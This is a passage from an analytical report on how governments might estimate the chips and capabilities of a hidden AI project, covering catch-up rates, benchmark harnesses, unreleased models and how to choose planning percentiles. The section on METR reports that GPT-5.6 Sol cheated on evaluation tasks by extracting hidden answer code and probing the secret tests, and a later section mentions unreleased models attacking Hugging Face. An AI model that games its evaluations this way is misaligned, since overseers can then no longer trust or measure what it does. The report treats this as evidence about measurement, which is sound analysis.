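
Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2025 study, thinks MIRI's method overstates the rate. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also replace some training compute with compute used while answering, which the estimate leaves out. He agreed, though, that 3× is too low for catching up. MIRI's researcher estimates 20× overall, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

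MIRI's researcher and Shah made similar forecasts that can be tested. DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach its September 2025 score on the Artificial Analysis index. MIRI's researcher expected someone to match that score within a year using about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah expected about 3 × 10^23. The deadline has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index. According to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek scored 66 on the old version, while the best model in the world scored only 60 on the version in use in June 2026. Settling the forecasts would require scoring the new models on the old tests.

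Some people doubt that efficiency improves at any steady exponential rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by a self-described non-expert, rejects the claims of Epoch AI and others, and points out that the nanochat project matches OpenAI's GPT-2, by then more than six years old, for a six-hundredth of the training cost. A 600-fold saving over six years is less than 3× a year, and part of it comes from cheaper chips.

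The catch-up rates are useful for estimating how soon a hidden project could match an existing model, provided that the project can learn from other people's models and papers. They don't show how far it could get ahead of everyone else. The estimates of 3× to 9× are more relevant to that question, but even they assume that the project makes or obtains its share of the world's new methods. Multiplying the hidden project's 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by 3,600 and concluding that it was years ahead would be a serious mistake.

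### Where the project would start

A hidden project can download the best open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and have that capability on its first day without any training. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. In yaroslavvb's comparison, the lag was 3.4 months when the open GLM-5.2 matched a closed OpenAI model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. A day later, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index.

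The true lag may be longer. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, because open models do worse on private tests. If that applies to Epoch's four-month figure, the lag is closer to eight months. Either way, an analyst should assume that any state has at least the capability of the best open models, even if it has no hidden chips.

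The open-weight floor would stop rising if all companies stopped publishing their models. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba had recently moved towards closed releases and that Meta was backing away from its earlier commitment to open models.

The project can also distil a stronger model, which means training on that model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word). Developers have copied much of DeepSeek-R1's ability into smaller models with only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch's best guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

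Smaller copies of a model perform worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent. A copy with 32 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token) scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Developers can also restrict access to their best models, and a project that sends a foreign company questions totaling billions of tokens leaves records there. The project could disguise its activity by using many accounts, or it could use copies that other companies in its country have already made.

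If a hidden project stole a model's weights, its minimum capability would immediately match that model's. The project would not get the training data, the code or the staff's knowledge, so making a better successor would still be hard, but it could run the model and train it further. This minimum depends on how well every leading developer protects its weights, and a developer may not know that someone has copied them.

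### What else the chips are for

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding, even though Epoch AI concluded that it very likely used less training compute. This was possible because developers had changed how they train models. Until late 2024, most of them used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for the later stages, known as post-training. Then they found ways to make reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks, much more productive.

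In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and its competitors were close behind. Epoch expected the drop in training spending to be temporary. Post-training had been a small part of the total cost, but if it kept growing so fast, it would become a large part in not much more than a year.

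Total compute at OpenAI rose during this time. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Training Grok 4 cost about $500 million, so a run of that size would have used only a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 budget. Epoch's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference. Copying methods that others have tested might not let a hidden project skip these experiments, since Epoch found that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, were also spending much more on experiments than on final runs.

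The assumption that a fifth of the hidden project's chips would work on the final run may therefore be too high. If only a tenth did, the run would use about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who saw evidence of a single run of that size could easily conclude that the project was small, even though it had 500,000 H100e.

The project also needs chips to run the model once it is trained. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s, not counting the memory needed to answer requests. A hundred thousand H100s could hold about 2,900 copies, each able to work on many tasks at once. A government that wanted the model for a few intelligence analysts would need far fewer copies, while one that wanted to automate a large part of its cyber operations or research would have to take chips away from training. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of running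 copies of a model on practice tasks. These copies don't need fast connections to one another, so the project could spread that work over several sites more easily than pre-training.

### How fast would Plan A's hidden project go?

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate how fast a hidden project could progress with a given stock of chips. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 under a deal between the United States and China, and would have arrived in 2030 without one.

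The team thinks the hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive because it would have so little compute relative to everyone else. The team assumes that about half of the scenario's 200 million H100e go to AI research and development. The hidden project's 500,000 would be one two-hundredth of that. How much this slows the project depends on how quickly returns to compute diminish. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to do what everyone else could do in one. If progress grew with the square root of compute, it would need about 14 years, and with the cube root about 6. These rules are only illustrations, but they show that the team's conclusion requires returns that don't diminish too quickly.

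A slow project's chips would also become outdated before it finished. Developers have used each generation of chips to train leading models for roughly four years, according to IFP, a US think tank. After that, the owner could keep using the old chips and fall further behind developers with newer ones, or acquire new chips and give monitors another chance to notice.

The argument depends on everyone else having an enormous amount of compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the current world total at about 20 million H100e and China's share, including chips it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e today would have 2.5 percent of the world total, ten times its share in the scenario, and would use more than a sixth of China's supply.

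Some readers objected that compute isn't the only thing that matters, because methods leak. Under Plan A the public can read all AI research, so the hidden project could use new methods without developing them. If it started 200 times behind in compute, it would reach a fixed level of capability after about five years if methods improved 3× a year, or about three years if they improved 6× a year. In a discussion of the team's *Additional research for Plan A*, a member replied that this was the reason for the plan's design: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". The deal therefore lets compute grow but slows progress in methods, so that there is less to leak. A leading developer also has some advantages that are hard to copy from a paper, such as a large library of practice tasks or software tuned to particular chips.

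That answer works only if the deal slows research. Another reader asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. If Scher is right that developers have worked out many innovations on fewer than eight chips, a shortage of compute wouldn't prevent that rediscovery. Other critics worry that someone will find a training method so efficient that modest hardware is enough, which would make the 200-fold gap matter very little. The team considers this less likely because compute has been so important to progress so far.

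The more serious objection is that AI may take over AI research itself. Forethought, a research organisation, considers this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If AI systems could fully automate the work of improving AI software, and each improvement made them better at finding the next one, progress could speed up without any new chips. Forethought argues that limits on hardware would then no longer prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. In that case, a few hundred thousand chips would be enough for a hidden project to build extremely powerful AI.

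How much automated AI researchers could help a hidden project depends partly on how many large experiments they need. An automated researcher can produce an idea in seconds, but testing it on a large model still takes chips and time, and the hidden project has few chips. If these tests are the main constraint, thousands of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. If small tests and careful reasoning can replace most of the large tests, the shortage matters much less. In April Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. It also pointed out that developers with more compute can run more of these systems, which would widen their lead over a small rival unless a deal required them to stop.

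The deal's start date therefore matters a lot. The same team member wrote that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal began when AI could already do the coding work of AI research, because the speed-up would then be well under way. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before that point, and the team member thought an even earlier start would be better.

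## Why is a capability harder to bound than a stock of chips?

A government that fears a hidden project mostly cares about what the finished model could do. Analysts can set an upper limit on a rival's chips, and a looser one on the computation those chips perform. The model itself lacks almost every property that makes chips countable:

| | AI chips | A model's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A few factories | A training run, a download, a theft or distillation |
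| Moving it | Freight and customs papers | A file transfer |
| A second one | Costs about as much as the first | Costs almost nothing |
| Improving it | Takes new hardware | Takes better tools or more training on the same chips |
| Outward signs | Buildings, power lines, heat | None until someone uses it |
| Unit | H100e, imperfect but widely shared | None agreed |

Moving 100,000 H100s means moving 12,500 servers of about 130 kg each, some 1,600 tonnes of equipment, to a site with 140 megawatts of spare power. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, at one byte each, would take a little over six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, and the sender would still have the original. If police confiscate 10,000 smuggled chips, the buyers have 10,000 fewer, but the owner of a model can replace nine confiscated copies from a tenth.

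A measurement of a model's capability can go out of date even if nobody alters the model file, because somebody may write better software to run it. Uranium under an unbroken seal cannot increase, so inspectors can reuse last year's weight. Capabilities also can't be added together as chips can. Two halls with 50,000 chips each together contain 100,000 chips, but two models that each solve half of a test may solve the same half.

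### One model, several measurements

Even testers with full use of a model can get very different results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

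The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and sends back its moves. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions so that Astra could reuse earlier work. The run with the better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

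Those two figures come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. At the same top setting, the scores still differ, at 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that with its reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points above its full-effort score in the standard harness. The lowest score at any setting was 17.5 percent. Someone could therefore cite a real result to argue either that the model is weak at these games or that the test is solved.

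ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with features its developer designed. Both are sensible, but people mix up the results. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent, achieved with the adapter, to the 7.8 percent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent.

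With GPT-5.6 Sol, the trouble was cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. On one of them, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it submitted work designed to reveal the secret tests that METR would use to mark it. METR tried three ways of scoring such attempts:

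| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes Sol could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving out the cheating removes all data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The interval then extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the figures robust.

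Testers who stick to one rule can still rank models. Under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. But models that cheat at different rates will swap places when the rule changes. The difference between rules is also large compared with the gaps that governments argue about. If time horizons doubled every four months, a 24-fold difference would equal about 18 months of progress, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models.

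METR also had far more help than any intelligence service will get from a rival. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR still had to rely on OpenAI's scores from other tests and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. An analyst assessing a hidden model would have only the trend, and the most worrying hidden projects are those that have departed from it.

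The same errors affect estimates that start from hardware. To estimate what 10^27 FLOP could produce, an analyst looks at known models trained with about that much compute. If testers can't agree within a factor of 24 on how capable a known model is, the estimate for a hidden model can't be more precise.

### Looking for a unit

Some researchers would rather measure something more basic than test scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports some of OpenAI's figures for a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began to solve long-standing open problems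 in mathematics consistently at around 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 percent for the models at 0.76.

A model can't cheat on this measure the way Sol cheated on METR's tasks, and the result doesn't depend on a harness. But no other laboratory has published such figures, and they would be hard to compare if one did. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. The first model's error is 0.90 per token and the second's is 0.69, so the second looks better. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead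 would fix this. Both developers would still have to run their models on the same text, though, and the owner of a hidden project would not volunteer to do that.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists other weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity can't fall to zero, because no one can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low it can go. Near that floor, small improvements would correspond to larger leaps in ability. The most important weakness for estimating hidden models is that perplexity describes only the first stage of training. Reasoning step by step before answering greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't change its perplexity.

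### Why a score is a lower bound

Solving a problem under fair conditions shows that a model can solve it, but a failure may mean either that the model is incapable or that the testers used a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the same weights could do on that test, and it rises whenever somebody finds a better way to elicit the model's abilities. It is not a lower bound on how useful the model is, because leaked questions and tuning to the test can push a score above what the model would achieve on fresh problems.

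The gains from better elicitation can be large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to how it ran GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the model's reasoning between steps and condensing long sessions. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. An outsider who had tested the same model with the ordinary set-up would have concluded that it could not complete the game.

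Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims an even bigger jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 percent in the official result to 99.95 percent. The company is describing its own product and may have used a different set of games, but ARC Prize's experiments make the claim less surprising. When ARC Prize's testers let Astra write and run code, the model built a program to solve a maze and then others to handle combat and moving patrols. A score achieved this way reflects both the model and its tools.

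Further training after the main run can add more capability. Pachocki thinks most of the later methods make use of intelligence that the first stage of training has already produced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that its gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If both are right, OpenAI's 2023 models had much ability that nobody yet knew how to bring out. A thief who copied the weights that year could have applied methods that others developed later.

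Post-training can take so little compute that a hidden project could substantially improve an existing model with a run too small for outsiders monitoring its hardware to notice. Analysts also don't know whether the project's staff are better or worse at elicitation than the people who test public models. If they are worse, they may not know what their own model can do.

### Models that stay inside

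A developer's public models understate its capabilities because its staff use newer models first. For example, OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August, six days before it started to release GPT‑6 Astra. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) described the new model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". About 10,000 agents, copies of the model equipped with tools, had worked together for 88 hours and shown that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted that the public had no access to the model.

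OpenAI published more of the model's work without releasing the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from 6 October, announced a large set of results, which The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counted as 722 papers. On 3 November, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the same model was the next GPT and would be out soon.

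OpenAI launched two models on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) distinguishes them from the unreleased systems that the company's staff are arguing about. On 1 December, Altman was still describing OpenAI's next class of models as something to look forward to, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). So customers seem to have still been waiting for the mathematics model three months after it found the proof.

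In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the step to Anthropic's Mythos models earlier in the year. The company had no plans to release the model and called such exploratory versions a standard part of research.

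Safety worries may now be widening the gap between the models AI companies have and the ones they release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits OpenAI's own statements. If the companies kept their best models internal, analysts in Beijing would have to judge American capability much as Washington now judges Chinese military projects.

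Different release habits also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose the best public American model is four months ahead of the best public Chinese one. If American companies hold each model back for three months and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the true lead is seven months. If the habits are reversed, it is one month. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that China operates models it has not made public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than it looks.

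A rival's public models therefore set only a lower bound on its capability. To find an upper bound, the analyst has to return to the chip count and the disputed rates of algorithmic efficiency.

### Which capability, and for what?

Even if an analyst knew the exact score of a rival's best model, that would not settle how dangerous the rival was. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means little in war, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are "good enough", the advantage depends on how fast a military deploys them, what operational data it has and whether it will use them in real work. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access only through the cloud, so the forces can't build its models into weapons or field equipment. An enemy would try to cut that connection in a war,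 so a worse model that runs on board a drone could be more useful.

Capability also depends on how many copies of a model can run, which a chip count does limit. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 130 billion tokens. A state that stole the weights but could run only 100 agents would need 8,800 hours, or about a year, to produce that many. For other work, a few copies are enough. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, and the average result in OpenAI's October release took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

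A minister deciding whether to restrict chip exports needs to know how many copies of a good model the rival could run next year. An official who protects the electricity grid needs to know the best hacking ability of any model the rival has, even if it can run only a few copies. A general needs to know what the rival's units already use. If a country had few chips, one superb stolen model and an army with years of practice flying AI-guided drones, calling it "six months behind" would mislead all three officials.

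### What use gives away

Capability is arguably easier to observe than weapons in one respect. A model is useful only when someone runs it, and its work can be visible to outsiders, whereas a warhead serves its purpose while sitting in a silo. The public learned of OpenAI's mathematics model eleven days after its training began. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so sceptics could test the result without seeing the model or trusting the company. In late October the company claimed three more results, including a disproof of an assumption about hard computing problems that researchers had accepted for nearly three decades, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*.

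Companies also have to attract customers, investors and staff, which is difficult without saying something about their work. Pachocki admitted that his perplexity figures give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands, but published them anyway. Sometimes a model's actions expose it without anyone having approved the disclosure. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for this year's attack on Hugging Face.

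But the owner chooses most of what outsiders see. 凤凰网 described the 10,000 agents as working with no human direction. OpenAI says its staff moved agents over from other problems, pooled the most useful ideas from different groups and passed them on, including to the group that found the proof. An analyst who relied on the news report would overrate how independently the model works. The proof is also evidence of skill in mathematics, but only weak evidence of whether the model could break into a power company's network.

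A military laboratory has no customers and little reason to publish. Using a model for cyberattacks every week would leave victims, some of whom would investigate. But if the laboratory saved the model for the first hours of a war, there would be no victims beforehand, and outsiders might have less evidence of it than of a warhead, which needs a missile or an aircraft to carry it.

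## How is a cautious estimate made, and where does it go wrong?

If a laboratory holds its model back until the first hours of a war, outsiders have almost nothing to measure. Its rivals still have to decide how much to spend on defences, which chips to sell abroad and whether to sign an agreement. For each decision they need a planning assumption about the laboratory's capabilities. How far that assumption should be from their best estimate depends on how harmful it would be to overestimate or underestimate those capabilities.

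### Choosing a percentile

Suppose a government is preparing for whatever a rival could do with smuggled chips. Each H100e by which it underestimates the stock costs it c_u, and each H100e by which it overestimates the stock costs it c_o. Let p be the probability that the true stock is no larger than the figure the government is using now. If it raises that figure by one chip, it has a probability p of wasting c_o and a probability 1 − p of saving c_u. Raising the figure is worthwhile as long as:

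(1 − p) × c_u > p × c_o

The government should stop where the two sides are equal:

p = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The best planning assumption is therefore a quantile of the best estimate, the value that the true stock has a probability p of not exceeding. If underestimating the stock by one chip does nine times as much harm as overestimating it by one, p is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, and the government should plan for the 90th percentile. At the 75th percentile, preparing for one more chip would have a 25 percent chance of preventing 9 units of harm and a 75 percent chance of causing 1, so it would be worth doing. At the 95th percentile, those chances would be 5 percent and 95 percent, so the planning assumption would be too high.

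Grid operators can use the same rule to decide how much reserve to hold when they rely on renewable energy. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives it for anyone who pays for protection against a loss. If protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the best amount to buy is again the 90th percentile. Picking a percentile from the best estimate doesn't change the estimate itself. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), which covers sales forecasting, similarly treats the whole probability distribution as the forecast and any single number taken from it as a decision.

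Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, with its interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, is close to a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. Under that assumption, the rule gives these figures:

| Cost of underestimating : overestimating | Percentile | Planning assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 25th | 460,000 H100e |
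| 1 : 1 | 50th | 660,000 H100e |
| 3 : 1 | 75th | 940,000 H100e |
| 9 : 1 | 90th | 1.3 million H100e |
| 99 : 1 | 99th | 2.2 million H100e |

Nobody can look up the right ratio of the harm from underestimating to the harm from overestimating. Underestimating could let a rival surprise a country with a much better AI system, and no great power has yet been through that. Overestimating can waste money, reduce chip sales, prevent a workable treaty and lead the rival to abandon its restraint. A defence minister would take the blame for a surprise and a trade minister for lost exports, so the two could propose very different ratios in good faith.

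The ratio also depends on the decision. Extra satellite images cost little if there is nothing to find, so it can make sense to search for a project at the 99th percentile. Bombing a data centre that turned out to be serving ordinary customers would be a disaster. For that decision, overestimating may do more harm than underestimating, and a cautious official would then act on a figure below the median.

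The ratio matters more when the estimate is more uncertain. Going from 9 : 1 to 99 : 1 raises the planning assumption for smuggled chips by a factor of 1.7. MIRI's estimate of yearly catch-up gains, 2× to 200×, is much wider. If it is also lognormal, the same change raises the planning assumption from 200× to about 1,300×. People who disagree about the ratio can therefore reach similar planning assumptions for chips but very different ones for capability.

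The rule is also limited by its assumption that the hundred-thousandth missed chip does as much harm as the first. If a rival could do something decisive with a million H100e but little with 900,000, all that matters is whether it has crossed that threshold, and the government should compare the outcomes directly.

### When a percentile isn't available

When analysts can't defend any probability distribution but can still count chips, they can work out a physical upper bound on training compute by assuming that one hidden project has all the unexplained chips and runs them at full speed. In the earlier invented example, a country had 200,000 H100e that nobody could trace. Running at full speed for a year on a single training run, they would perform about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the largest run that Epoch's growth trend implies for December 2026. If a project had the same chips but used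 a fifth of them for a 90-day run at 30 percent of full speed, it would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 70 times less.

An upper bound is most useful when it is small. If a rival could do nothing dangerous even with every missing chip, nobody needs to argue about probabilities. A large bound shows only that analysts can't rule out the danger. The method also depends on an accurate chip count, and it can't bound capability, because no one has found a physical limit on algorithmic efficiency close to current practice.

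Weighted scenarios suit cases where the possibilities differ in kind. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the rival has no hidden project, a 12 percent chance that it has a small one with 50,000 H100e, and a 3 percent chance that it has a large one with 500,000. The average is 21,000 H100e, which matches none of the three. It is more helpful to ask what each available policy would cost in each scenario. These costs are invented, in billions of dollars:

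| Policy | No project (85%) | Small project (12%) | Large project (3%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 20 | 100 | 5.4 |
| Expand monitoring | 5 | 10 | 45 | 6.8 |
| Crash programme of defences | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The government should carry on as now if it goes by average cost, but this choice is sensitive to the probability of a large project, which nobody knows well. If that probability were 6 percent and the probability of no project were 82 percent, expanding monitoring would have a slightly lower average cost.

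A government that can't agree on the probabilities can minimise its worst regret instead. Regret is the difference between what a policy costs and what the best policy for that scenario would have cost. Carrying on as now has a regret of 60 if there is a large project, because the crash programme would have cost 40 instead of 100. The crash programme has a regret of 40 if there is no project. Expanding monitoring never has a regret above 5, so a government using this method would choose it.

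Planning on the worst means choosing the policy whose highest cost is lowest. The highest costs are 100, 45 and 40, so the choice is the crash programme, at 40. All three methods are reasonable, but they lead to three different policies on the same numbers.

A weakness of minimising regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option wins. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option, an attack on a suspected site, which costs 3 if the site holds a large project and 200 otherwise. Its worst regret is 200, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the lowest possible cost for a large project from 40 to 3, which raises the worst regret of expanding monitoring to 42. The crash programme now wins because its worst regret is still 40. Officials who use this method should decide which options are serious before they start.

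Another approach is to look for policies that do tolerably well in every scenario. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sets out eight possible AI futures and argues that Washington should not plan for only one of them. This approach suits long-term strategy better than decisions such as how many inspectors to train.

### How caution multiplies

Analysts estimate a hidden training run by multiplying several uncertain numbers, and a careful analyst may choose a high value for each. The product is then at a higher percentile than any of the inputs, an effect that Bogen (1994) called "creeping safety" in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*.

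Take three independent factors, each lognormal, with a 95th percentile three times its median. Multiplying the three high values gives 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 times the median. The true 95th percentile of the product is much lower, because when one factor is unusually high the others probably aren't. To find it, convert the factors to logarithms, so that multiplying becomes adding:

1. A 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.668.
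2. The variances of independent quantities add, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.668 × √3, or 1.157.
3. The 95th percentile of the product is therefore e^(1.645 × 1.157), about 6.7 times the median.
4. The logarithm of 27 is 3.296, which is 2.85 standard deviations above the median, near the 99.8th percentile.

The analyst meant to leave a 1-in-20 chance of being too low, but planning for 27 times the median left a chance of only about 1 in 450. By the quantile rule, planning for the 95th percentile means treating an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. The analyst's plan unintentionally treats it as about 450 times as bad.

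This holds only if the factors are independent. If they tend to be high together, stacking the high values is less of an exaggeration:

| Correlation between each pair (in logarithms) | True 95th percentile | Percentile at which 27× lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7× | 99.8th |
| 0.25 | 10.3× | 99th |
| 0.5 | 14.7× | 97.8th |
| 1 | 27× | 95th |

For a hidden AI project, some factors probably rise together. A state with a skilled security service may be good at both smuggling chips and stealing methods, and a leader who cares enough to hide a project will probably give it more chips for longer. Other factors trade off against each other. Scattering chips over many small sites hides more of them but lowers the fraction of their top speed that they reach. An analyst who combines the largest hidden stock with the best utilisation may therefore be describing a project that nobody could build.

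The ranges from the estimate of a hidden project's training run give a more realistic example. Suppose the project has 500,000 H100e and uses 10 to 50 percent of them for the run, which lasts 60 to 180 days at 20 to 40 percent of the chips' top speed. If each range is an 80 percent interval for an independent lognormal factor, the median run is about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP and the 90th percentile is about 8 × 10^26. Multiplying the top values of the three ranges gives about 1.6 × 10^27, which is near the 98th percentile.

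Margins can also compound as an estimate passes between offices. Suppose an analyst reports the 90th percentile of Epoch's estimate, 1.3 million H100e, without saying that it includes a margin. A second office takes it for a median, assumes a similar spread and reports its own 90th percentile, about 2.5 million. A third office repeats the mistake and reports about 4.9 million. That would be more than a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and under Epoch's distribution the chance of a figure that high is far less than one in a thousand. Yet each office applied only the margin that the 9 : 1 ratio justifies. The US Senate committee that investigated the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found a related fault, which it called layering. In "a few significant instances", analysts had built assessments on earlier judgements without carrying the uncertainty forward, according to the committee's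 conclusions as reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

Most of the evidence on compounding comes from American regulation of pollution and cancer risks. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) points out that an assessor who uses double the expected value for each of five independent factors ends up with 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, specialists had tried two values for each of only three factors, and the resulting risk estimates differed by a factor of 35,000. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* similarly argues that, in its rules for cleaning up polluted sites, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided what level of risk was acceptable and then issued guidelines that lead to far greater protection than that level requires.

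Some experts reject the charge of excessive caution. A senior risk assessor at the US workplace safety agency wrote in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?* that Congress might be wrong to make it. Members of a National Academies committee wanted the EPA to give equal weight to whether each default assumption was scientifically plausible and whether it tended to protect the public. Those standards may work well for a single assumption, but three assumptions that each meet them can still multiply to an implausible result, so somebody also has to check the final estimate.

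### Planning on the worst

Some people think governments should prepare for the worst instead of relying on percentile estimates. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, two RAND researchers, Chorev and Predd (2025), argue that leaders rarely get to choose their crises. They cite the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In their view, policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. They expect AI to be even more disruptive and want Washington to work out in advance which trade-offs it may face and what it can do now.

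This is a good argument for writing plans, because little is lost if a plan is never used. By the quantile rule, it is worth having one even for a very unlikely case. The argument is weaker for expensive steps, such as building defences on the assumption that the worst has already happened. Chorev and Predd, writing about AI's effects on national security in general, ask policymakers to debate the competing strategies "with humility and caution".

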